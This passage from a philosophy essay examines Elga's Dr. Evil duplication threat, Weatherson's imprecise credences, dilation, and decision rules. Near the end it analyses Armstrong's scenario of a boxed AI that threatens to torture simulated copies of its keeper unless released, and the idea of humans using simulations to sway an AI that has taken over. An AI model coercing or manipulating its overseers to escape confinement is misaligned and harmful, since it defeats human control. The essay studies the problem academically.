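Each duplicate gets 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 once, yet two of the three members assign B a higher credence than A. Weatherson therefore requires the set of functions to include every function that results from shuffling a member's credences among similar predicaments. Formally, for any set T of similar predicaments, any one-to-one mapping g of T onto itself and any function Pr in the set of functions, that set must also contain a function Pr′ such that Pr(A) = Pr′(g(A)) for every A in T. The committee above needs three more members to meet this requirement. A single function that gives each duplicate 1/3 also meets it, so symmetry does not count against INDIFFERENCE, and Weatherson's case for a range rests on the point about ignorance.

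Using ranges of credence also removes Morgan's contradiction. She had calculated that the number L on her left leg is certain to be smaller than the number R on her right leg given any value of L, and certain not to be given any value of R. Weatherson suggests that when L is some number l, her credence that L is at least R should range from 0 to f(l), where f is any function that rises towards 1 as l grows. If f(l) is l/(l + 1), for instance, the range is 0 to 0.5 when L is 1 and 0 to 0.98 when L is 57. Treating R in the same way gives a range of 0.01 to 1 when R is 68. These ranges overlap, so Morgan no longer has one credence given every value of L and a different one given every value of R.

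She can also keep countable additivity. No single countably additive function can treat infinitely many serial numbers alike, but a set of such functions can. For every function in the set that gives number 3 a higher probability than number 1,000,003, the set includes another with those two probabilities swapped.

### What Al learns when he wakes

Elga's coin argument, if it works, proves that Al's credence should be exactly one half, so Weatherson has to find a mistake in it. He looks for one in the COMA case, where only Al wakes after heads and only the duplicate wakes after tails. Elga holds that whoever wakes should still have a credence of 10% in heads, because he has learned nothing relevant to the toss. Weatherson gives four reasons for doubting this.

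One objection is that Al always learns something on waking, perhaps that he is thinking about the money supply or his kidneys. He did not know beforehand which thoughts he would have, and he does not know that they are equally likely for Al and the duplicate. Bradley (2007), in *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs or Tom Bayes Meets John Perry*, replies that the duplicates can be identical down to the last molecule, in identical surroundings. If Al would wake up thinking about his kidneys, so would the duplicate, and the thought is therefore not evidence for being one rather than the other. This reply seems right for perfect duplicates.

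Weatherson's next reason concerns *externalism about evidence*, the view that two people whose experiences feel the same can have different evidence. Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence is what they know. So if someone knows they have hands, their evidence rules out being a brain in a vat, even if many such brains have experiences that feel the same. John Campbell applies a similar idea to experience. On his view, prisoners looking at duplicate coffee cups in duplicate cells have different experiences because they are looking at different cups. INDIFFERENCE would then be true but useless, since no two people would ever be in similar predicaments.

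Weatherson admits that assuming externalism would beg the question against Elga. He argues instead that even if externalism is false, Al may not know this in COMA, and then he does not know whether waking up is evidence that he is Al. Weatherson concludes that Al's credence in heads should spread over a range that includes 10%. Al could also respond to this doubt with a single compromise credence slightly above 10%, and Elga's premise would fail either way.

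Bradley answers that Al has only his internal state to go on, whatever we call his evidence, but concedes that this will not convince an externalist. Builes avoids the dispute because his version of the principle covers only positions compatible with the person's evidence and leaves open what counts as evidence. An externalist can accept that principle, but it may then not apply to Dr. Evil. If he knows that he is Dr. Evil, his evidence rules out his being Dup, and he can ignore the letter.

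Weatherson also denies that Al should keep his credence at 10% just because he has no reason to raise or lower it. Al could instead widen it to a range, which would neither raise nor lower it. Weatherson's remaining argument uses an example about a horse race, which is easier to assess with a formula from Azhar and colleagues.

### The charge of circularity

Azhar and colleagues reject Elga's claim that Al has neither gained nor lost relevant information. Al used to know who he was and no longer does. He has also learned that his identity matches the way the coin landed. How this should affect his credence in heads depends on how likely he already thought it was that he was Al.

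Let c be the chance of heads, and let a be the credence in being Al that he would have on waking in TOSS AND DUPLICATION, where both people wake. By Bayes' theorem, his credence in heads on waking in COMA should be

ca / (ca + (1 − c)(1 − a)).

If c is 0.1 and a is 0.9, this is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 0.5. Other values of a give:

| Prior credence in being Al | Credence in heads in COMA |
|---|---|
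| 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 |

The credence in heads stays at 10% only if Al began with an even split, which is what Elga set out to prove. When Azhar and colleagues put the corrected figure into Elga's proof, they get back whatever value of a they started with. They deny that anyone can derive INDIFFERENCE from the coin, but they still consider it a reasonable default for someone who has no reason to favour either identity, and agree that Dr. Evil should surrender.

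Elga told Azhar and colleagues by email that the argument is not circular if one accepts premise 3 without a defence, provided that the premise appeals to people who are not already committed to INDIFFERENCE. Azhar and colleagues agree, but the premise does not appeal to them.

Bradley offers independent support for the disputed premise. He argues that changes in self-locating belief that a person could foresee, as when someone on a rollercoaster reaches a point they knew they would reach, should never alter their credence about what the world is like. He calls this the Relevance-Limiting Thesis. Al knew that someone would wake up unsure whether he was Al, so on this thesis his credence in heads should stay at 10%. But Elga can't use the thesis, because he thinks that Sleeping Beauty's credence in heads should fall from 1/2 to 1/3 when she wakes. Bradley rejects that answer because it conflicts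 with the thesis.

Builes has a better argument against a lopsided prior, and it doesn't need a coin toss. Suppose that someone is about to torture one of two duplicates, and each is 90% confident of being the one who will be spared. Each then thinks, "I am probably safe and my twin will probably be tortured." They have the same evidence, and each can work out that the other disagrees. Builes finds it strange that they are forced to disagree. An even split removes the disagreement, but so does a symmetrical range, because both twins can then have a credence of 0.2 to 0.8 in being the victim. The argument therefore works against a prior of 0.9 but not against Weatherson's position.

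### Mack's die and the Gold Cup

In Weatherson's horse-race example, Mack rolls a fair die to choose which of the six horses in the Gold Cup to bet on. His neighbour Jane knows this, but she knows nothing about horses and has not seen the die. Her credence that it landed 2 is 1/6, while her credence that horse 2 won is a wide range. Then she hears a party next door and realises that Mack has won. She now knows that the die landed 2 if and only if horse 2 won, so her credences in the two claims must match. Weatherson thinks that her credence about the die should change from 1/6 to a range. Statisticians call this widening of a precise credence in response to new evidence *dilation*.

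Al learns the same kind of thing in COMA, namely that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. If his prior credence in being Al ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, the formula widens his credence in heads from 0.1 to a range of roughly 0.03 to 0.31. If that prior ranged from 0 to 1, his credence in heads also comes to range from 0 to 1.

Bradley argues that what Jane knows about the die should instead settle her opinion about the horses, because uncertainty comes from a lack of information. But Mack chose his horse at random, so his winning gives her no evidence about which horse was fastest. If she had begun with a precise credence of 0.3 that horse 2 would win, she should keep it when she hears the party, and her credence that the die landed 2 should rise to 0.3. Repeating this calculation for every function in her set produces dilation.

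Bradley also considers a race between two horses in which Mack picks a horse by tossing a coin with a 99% chance of picking horse 1. Bradley says that when Jane hears Mack has won, she should become 99% confident in horse 1 rather than stay as uncertain as before. Weatherson told him in 2004 that her credence should remain a range but move upwards. The arithmetic supports this, since a credence in horse 1 of 0.2 to 0.8 becomes 0.96 to 0.997. It becomes exactly 99% only if she began at exactly 50%, so Bradley's example relies on applying an indifference principle to the horses.

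Bradley also worries that, on Weatherson's view, nobody could ever get rid of uncertainty. A person who has no idea how many cards are in a deck is uncertain whether they will draw the ace of spades, and Bradley thinks they would stay uncertain even after learning that there are 52. This doesn't follow from the formal theory. Once every function in the set reflects that there are 52 cards, each gives the ace a probability of 1/52. Al remains uncertain because he has learned nothing comparable about who he is.

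### White's coin and Joyce's defence

Roger White argued in 2010 that dilation discredits imprecise credence altogether. Topey's *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* sets out White's puzzle. Mark has no idea whether some claim p is true, and his credence in it is the whole range from 0 to 1. Jack, who knows whether p is true, paints over a fair coin. He writes "p" on one side and "not p" on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. When the coin lands with "p" up, Mark learns that it landed heads if and only if p is true, so his credence in heads dilates from 1/2 to the whole range. It would have dilated in the same way if "not p" had come up.

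White objects that this violates the Reflection Principle, according to which a person who knows what credence they will rationally have later should have that credence now. The principle would require Mark to give up his credence of 1/2 before the toss, though he knows the coin is fair.

The objection also applies to Al. Suppose he wakes in TOSS AND DUPLICATION with a credence ranging from 0.2 to 0.8 that he is Al, and the researchers are about to tell him either that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al, or that it landed heads if and only if he is the duplicate. Either message will change his credence in heads from 0.1 to a range of about 0.03 to 0.31. He knows this in advance, so by White's reasoning he should already have that range.

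A precise credence of 0.8 in being Al doesn't have this problem. One message would raise his credence in heads to 0.31 and the other would lower it to 0.03, and the average of these, weighted by how likely each message is, is 0.1. So White's argument does not establish premise 3 by itself. But it rules out ranges of credence, and Weatherson's own demand for symmetry rules out unequal credences, so anyone who accepts both is left with a credence of one half in being Al.

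James Joyce, a philosopher who defends imprecise credences, replied to White in the same year. He calls dilation "entirely unavoidable on any view that allows imprecise probabilities", but denies that Mark would end up with the same beliefs either way. In Al's case, the committee members who are confident that he is Al become more confident of heads after the first message and less confident after the second. The range is the same after either message, but the members swap places within it. Each member's credence also satisfies Reflection individually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a person's belief state is the whole set of functions, and that the range for a single claim describes it incompletely.

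Topey is not persuaded. He describes a man with a hangover whose credence that Amanda came to his party is 0.3. The man is more confident that Becky came, and as confident about Carl as about Becky. Tomorrow a friend will tell him either that Amanda came if and only if Becky did, or that she came if and only if Carl did. Either way his credence about Amanda will be 0.5, and Topey thinks it obvious that the man should adopt that figure today, even though the two messages would leave him with different beliefs about how Amanda's attendance relates to other people's. Topey thinks Joyce's two states differ only in this way. Joyce can still insist that which committee member has which credence in heads is part of what Al thinks about heads, but he must then explain why the same kind of difference does not matter in the party case.

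### Which range?

Weatherson's proposal also leaves open which range to adopt. Builes asks why anyone should choose 0.317 to 0.753 over 0.292 to 0.819. A symmetrical range like 0.2 to 0.8 is less odd, but one can still ask why it should not be 0.3 to 0.7. Joyce's account of the committee partly answers this. He treats the committee as a formal model of someone who makes only comparative judgements, such as that one claim is more likely than another, and such a person need not have exact endpoints in mind.

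The least arbitrary range is 0 to 1, but Builes objects to that too, because a person should be more confident that 2 + 2 = 4 than that they are in one of two indistinguishable rooms. On the usual definition, which Weatherson adopts, one claim is more probable than another only if every probability function in the set representing the person's credences makes it more probable, and at least one function in this set assigns probability 1 to being in that room. Excluding the endpoints would solve this problem but not *belief inertia*. Suppose that a lamp lights up nine times in ten for the original and one time in ten for the duplicate, and that Al sees it light up. A credence of 0.5 in being Al rises to 0.9, and a range of 0.2 to 0.8 moves up to about 0.69 to 0.97. A range of 0 to 1 does not change, and seeing more such lamps light up would not narrow it. Weatherson therefore needs a narrower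 range, even though he has no principled way to choose one.

Weatherson notes that Bradley Monton had already discussed a credence range of 0 to 1/2 for heads in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Daniel Singer later defended that range, arguing that Beauty's evidence is too incomplete to support a precise credence. Namjoong Kim replied that Singer relies on an analogy with a variant of the puzzle that leaves out an important detail. Kim said that once the detail is added, either the variant no longer calls for a range or the analogy fails.

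In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga rejects ranges of credence altogether. He argues from how a person with such a range would respond to a pair of bets.

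## What the dispute implies for threats against copies

Dr. Evil has ten minutes to answer the letter, so he must decide what to do as well as what to believe. Suppose he cares only about what happens to the man now reading the letter. If that man is the original, he loses 1 unit, the value of his plans, by surrendering and nothing by refusing. If he is the copy, he loses 5 units through torture by refusing and nothing by surrendering. Let q be his credence that he is the copy. His expected loss is then 1 − q if he surrenders and 5q if he refuses, so he should refuse only if q is below 1/6.

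If he follows INDIFFERENCE, q is 0.5. Surrendering then has an expected loss of 0.5 and refusing an expected loss of 2.5, so he surrenders. He also surrenders if his probability functions range from 0.2 to 0.8 for q, because even at 0.2, the value most favourable to refusing, the expected loss is 0.8 for surrendering and 1 for refusing. If they range from 0 to 1, refusing has the lower expected loss on the functions that put q below 1/6, and surrendering has the lower expected loss on those that put it above 1/6.

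Dogramaci and colleagues examine another alternative to INDIFFERENCE, a bias against believing that one is the victim of deception. In their running example, a person gives a deceived position one tenth as much credence as an undeceived position in the same world. If Dup counts as deceived, Dr. Evil's credence that he is Dup is 1/11, and he refuses to surrender.

The number of copies also matters. Suppose the PDF has made 1,000 and threatens them all:

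| | Credence in being a copy (one copy) | Advice | Credence in being a copy (1,000 copies) | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.5 | Surrender | 0.999 | Surrender |
| Range of 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | Surrender | 0.996 to 0.9998 | Surrender |
| Range of 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Functions disagree | 0 to 1 | Functions disagree |
| Tenfold bias | 0.09 | Refuse | 0.99 | Surrender |

Weatherson does not say how a range like 0.2 to 0.8 should change as the number of duplicates grows. The table is based on the assumption that each function favours one predicament over another by at most four to one, as in the original range. With the tenfold bias, Dr. Evil does not surrender if there is one copy, is exactly undecided if there are two, and surrenders if there are three. Only the range of 0 to 1 stays the same however many copies there are.

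On Weatherson's position, Dr. Evil is therefore free not to surrender only if the range is wide enough for the stakes. The position never shows that refusing is right, because Weatherson's symmetry requirement means that for every function that makes Dr. Evil less than 50% confident of being the copy, another makes him more than 50% confident. As long as torture is worse for him than surrender, surrender is the better choice under at least one function.

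### The brain race

Elga is uncomfortable with his own advice because Dr. Evil could have prepared for the letter by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in a state matching his own and each facing torture if it surrendered. When he read the letter, he would be confident that he was one of those brains, so he should refuse to surrender. The PDF could prepare in advance for this with thousands of brains that face torture unless they surrender, and Dr. Evil could respond with millions.

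With the losses above and equal credence, the side with more hostages wins. If Dr. Evil has 300 brains and the PDF has only Dup, surrendering has an expected loss of about 4.97 and refusing about 0.02. A tenfold bias against being deceived only gives Dr. Evil an advantage of two copies. Under the four-to-one limit, the PDF needs more than four times as many copies as he has brains before every credence function recommends surrender, so it would need 401 to overcome 100. Adding copies does not change a credence range of 0 to 1, but with that range Dr. Evil gets no advice.

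A referee objected to Elga that Dr. Evil believes the brains exist only because he remembers making them, and that if he trusts this memory, he should also trust that he is the man who made them. Elga replies that each brain would also seem to remember making the brains, which is the answer he gave about Dr. Evil's childhood memories.

The race is a weak argument against INDIFFERENCE. If a lottery had assigned 302 strangers to 302 identical rooms, and everyone knew that surrendering would bring torture in 300 of them, nobody would find it strange to base the decision on those numbers. Dr. Evil's case is disturbing because anyone with the technology can change the numbers.

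### Choosing with a range of credence

Elga rejects ranges of credence because he thinks no acceptable rule tells people how to act on one. Roberts, in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, sets out the argument as a choice among three rules:

- Demanding: an option is permissible only if it is best according to every function in the set.
- Strict: the person selects one function from the set and does whatever is best according to it.
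- Permissive: an option is permissible if it is best according to at least one function.

If Dr. Evil's range of credences is 0 to 1, then under the demanding rule he may neither surrender nor refuse. The strict rule gives him an answer, but someone who always acts on one selected function behaves just like someone with a precise credence. The permissive rule lets him do either. This rule fits Weatherson's position best, but Elga's pair of bets is a counterexample to the rule.

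Let H be any claim for which a person's credence ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, such as "I am the copy". Bet A wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is false and loses $10 if it is true. The person knows that she will be offered both bets, one after the other, and taking both guarantees her a profit of $5. But bet A has an expected value of minus $5 when H is given a probability of 0.2, and so does bet B when H is given a probability of 0.8. The permissive rule therefore lets her decline both, which is foolish. Weatherson's sea monster Scylla had excused Morgan for a similar mistake because Dr. Evil did not offer her both bets at once. That excuse is weaker here because the bettor knows in advance that she will be offered both.

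A defender of the permissive rule could say that declining either bet is rational but declining both is not. Elga replies by comparing two people who are considering bet B, one who has declined bet A and one who was never offered it. They have the same options, possible winnings and opinion about H, yet on this proposal only the first must take bet B.

Roberts avoids the problem by treating a range of credences as a case of vagueness. On his account, the bettor has a single precise credence in H, but it is indeterminate which one, just as it can be indeterminate exactly where baldness begins. She should do whatever is best by that credence, so it can be indeterminate what she should do. If she declines both bets, she has definitely made a mistake, though it is indeterminate which refusal was the mistake. Declining bet A does not change what rationality requires of her when she considers bet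 B, so Elga's comparison is no longer a problem.

This makes ranges of credence coherent, but it doesn't help Dr. Evil much. If his range is 0 to 1, it is indeterminate whether he should surrender, yet he must decide within ten minutes. Weatherson accepts this kind of result, writing that when people must make decisions that depend on who they are, their ignorance provides "little or no guidance".

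Other philosophers have defended ranges of credence against Elga more directly. Seamus Bradley (not the Bradley who defends Elga's premise about the coin) and Steele argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the rule of choosing the option whose minimum expected utility, across all the credence functions in the range, is highest.

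That rule can handle Elga's bets if the bettor looks ahead. If she takes bet A, she will want bet B as well, because adding it turns a possible loss into a certain gain of $5. If she declines bet A, she will decline bet B too and gain nothing. She should therefore take both.

Under the same rule, Dr. Evil should surrender even if his range is 0 to 1, because the worst expected loss is 1 if he surrenders and 5 if he refuses. Someone who agrees with Weatherson about what Dr. Evil should believe can still agree with Elga about what he should do. The rule also ends the brain race early. Once Dr. Evil has a single brain in a vat that faces torture if it surrenders, the worst case is 5 for both options, however many copies the PDF makes. This depends on the full range, and the numbers of copies matter again under any narrower range that limits how far one predicament can outweigh another.

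### A bias against being deceived

Dogramaci and colleagues have a different reason for considering unequal credences. Some cosmological theories predict vast numbers of Boltzmann brains, which arise from random fluctuations and exist only for a moment. Some of these brains would have exactly the experiences of an ordinary person. The best scientific evidence might support a theory on which most of the people and brains with your evidence are hallucinating. In a 2025 paper, *Boltzmann Brains and Cognitive Instability*, Elga points out that equal credence would then force you either to reject the theory, despite the evidence, or to conclude that you are probably hallucinating yourself.

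A person with a strong enough bias can think that. Dogramaci and colleagues note that many answers to scepticism seem to justify trust only in oneself. For instance, some philosophers argue that you may assume you are not deceived because inquiry would otherwise be hopeless, but this gives you no reason to assume the same of other people. Under equal credence, you can be confident that you are undeceived only if you are confident that most people with your evidence are too. So if engineers were about to perfect a technology for putting people in vats, you would have to expect something to stop them.

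The bias also causes problems, the first of which concerns chance. Suppose someone is in a green room on Monday, and a fair coin is tossed that night. If it lands heads, the only person on Tuesday is in a white room under green light, and so is deceived. If it lands tails, the only person on Tuesday is in a room that really is green. Each result starts with a probability of 1/2, which is divided among the people who exist if that result occurs, with anyone who isn't deceived getting ten times the share of anyone who is. The person on Monday then gets 10/11 of the probability of heads, but only 1/2 of the probability of tails. On learning that it is Monday, a person should therefore be 20/31, or about 65%, confident that a fair coin will land heads that night.

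Dogramaci and colleagues can avoid this result by allowing that a person might not have existed. A person's existence then counts as evidence for worlds with more people, especially more undeceived people. This is a version of the Self-Indication rule, and it also gives the answer 1/3 in the Sleeping Beauty problem.

Both versions face another problem. A blindfolded woman knows that the wall in front of her will look red when she opens her eyes, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is white and trick lighting will make it look red. She is not deceived yet, so the bias does not affect her credence. Once she sees red, trick lighting would mean that she is being deceived, so her credence in it falls to about 0.1%. She expected to see red and could foresee this change, so it violates the Reflection Principle. She could even become more confident that the lighting is normal just by choosing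 to open her eyes. Applying the bias to a person's whole life avoids this problem, but brings back the conflict with chance.

It is also hard to say who counts as deceived. Someone who presses a button to shine red light on a wall they know to be white has a misleading experience, but they should not become more confident that the wall is red. Dogramaci and colleagues consider counting people as deceived when the credences that are rational for them are inaccurate. This definition is circular, because the bias is supposed to determine which credences are rational.

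The same difficulty arises for Dup. His surroundings are fake, but he has read a letter explaining how they were faked. He is badly deceived if he should be 10/11 confident that he is on the moon, but only unsure if he should be evenly divided. We therefore cannot assume that the bias against deception favours Dr. Evil. Dogramaci and colleagues do not endorse the bias, and say they know of no principled, non-circular way to choose whom it should count against.

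### Credence as a measure of concern

Adlam denies that there is a correct credence for Dr. Evil to find. She imagines that experimenters make five copies of a sleeping person and assign them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. For a year they feed each copy in proportion to its number, so the copies end up with very different masses. When the copies wake, and before they notice their size, each bets on which number it was assigned. They are all in the same state of mind, so they bet the same way. If they want as many copies as possible to win, they should bet on 1, which wins for two of them. If they care more about heavier copies, betting on 10 may be better.

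An outside observer could describe the first policy as equal credence in being each copy, and the second as credence in proportion to mass. In general, if the copies assign a weight to each copy's winnings, the credences that best serve their goal are those weights, scaled to add up to 1. Their choice of goal determines these credences, so no experiment could show that they had chosen the wrong ones. Adlam concludes that such credences act as a "caring measure", and that rationality does not determine whom people should care about.

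Dr. Evil's decision then depends on how much he cares about each of the two men. If he gives Dup's welfare a weight below 1/6 and his own the rest, he should refuse. On Adlam's view, unlike Elga's, he makes no mistake if he sticks to his earlier resolution not to care about duplicates at all.

One could object that Dr. Evil's goal is to protect the man now reading the letter, whichever of the two he is. Adlam replies that there are only two ways to identify that man. If he is "the one on the moon" or "the one in the lab", nothing remains uncertain. If he is simply "me", no series of trials could favour a credence of 1/2, because nobody could follow the same "me" from one trial to the next. This is a good argument against trying to prove INDIFFERENCE by counting winning bets. It is less convincing as advice to the reader of the letter, who wants to know how afraid he should be and who, if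 he is Dup, would not be comforted by a resolution not to care about Dup.

### A threat from a confined AI

In 2010 Stuart Armstrong imagined a superintelligent AI in a "box", where it can only compute and talk to its keeper. To get out, it tells him that it is simulating a huge number of conscious copies of him, all in his current situation, and that it will torture every copy who refuses to release it. It then asks how sure he is that he is outside the box. Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) retells the story under the name "simulation capture". The threat closely resembles the PDF's letter, though few discussions of it name Elga or Weatherson.

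The keeper has to consider whether the copies exist, whether their states of mind are indistinguishable from his, and how to divide his credence if both are true. Elga and Weatherson disagree only about the third question. In Elga's story, the first two are settled, since the PDF never lies and Dr. Evil knows that Dup's experiences match his own. The keeper cannot be sure of either, because the AI has an obvious motive to lie, he cannot check its claim, and it may not know enough about his mind to copy it.

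INDIFFERENCE divides credence only within a possible world. Suppose the keeper has a credence of 1% that the AI has made a million perfect copies of him. Under INDIFFERENCE, his credence that he is a copy is then just under 1%, and a billion copies would not raise it above 1%. If release and torture were only as bad for him as surrender and torture are for Dr. Evil, he should refuse. Releasing a dangerous AI would presumably be far worse for the real keeper than surrender is for Dr. Evil. If release has a badness of 100 and torture a badness of 5, he should release the AI only if he is more than 95% confident that he is a copy. A follower of Elga can therefore dismiss the threat by doubting that the AI has made the copies.

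The Self-Indication rule makes the threat more dangerous. It increases the credence of a world in proportion to the number of people in it who could be the keeper. If his credence in the AI's million copies is initially only one in ten thousand, the rule raises his credence in being a copy to 100/101, or about 99%. A tenfold bias against being deceived lowers this to 10/11, but the AI could raise it back to 100/101 by claiming to have ten million copies. The keeper is safe only if his credence in the AI's claim falls at least as fast as the claimed number of copies rises, which is reasonable if he knows the limits of its hardware. Elga's answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem is an instance of this rule, so the threat is a bigger problem for him than INDIFFERENCE alone would suggest.

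If the keeper is certain that the copies exist and match him, he is in Dr. Evil's position. If he divides his credence equally among himself and a million copies, as Elga's principle requires, he is almost certain that he is a copy, and he should release the AI at any ordinary stakes. If his credence that he is a copy instead ranges from 0 to 1, releasing the AI is best on some of his credence functions and refusing is best on others, and Weatherson's view requires neither.

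He may have other reasons to refuse or to give in that do not depend on INDIFFERENCE. If the AI can predict that he will never yield to threats, it gains nothing by making one. And if he cares about the copies for their own sake, the threat to torture them is a reason to give in even if he is certain that he is not one of them.

### The simulation argument

INDIFFERENCE also does not apply to imperfect copies, whose memories or experiences differ from the keeper's. To frighten him with threats against those copies, the AI would need a broader principle, like the one in Nick Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument. Bostrom argued that most people with experiences like ours live in simulations, unless almost all civilisations die out before they can simulate many of their ancestors or almost all choose not to. He then claimed that a person's credence in being simulated should equal the proportion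 of such people who are simulated. Unlike Elga's principle, his covers people whose experiences are only of the same general kind.

Weatherson criticised this step in *Are You a Sim?* (2003), two years before his reply to Elga. He distinguished four readings of Bostrom's principle and argued that none supports the conclusion. Bostrom replied in 2005, partly by addressing the view that people with matching experiences can have different evidence. Azhar and colleagues note that Jonathan Birch (2013) considered whether Elga's principle could justify Bostrom's assumptions, but rejected the simulation argument. Birch objected that Bostrom relies on our evidence about the physical limits of computers while denying that we have good evidence about our own physical make-up. Adlam would restrict Bostrom's conclusion to people who care equally about all their subjectively identical copies.

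Some writers have reversed the threat and asked whether humans could use simulations to influence an AI that had taken over the world. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. Here the AI is in Dr. Evil's position and must consider whether it is inside a simulation whose makers will judge how it treats humanity. If it divides its credence equally among matching situations, enough credible simulations could persuade it to spare people. If its credence instead spans the whole interval from 0 to 1, adding simulations will not change its mind.
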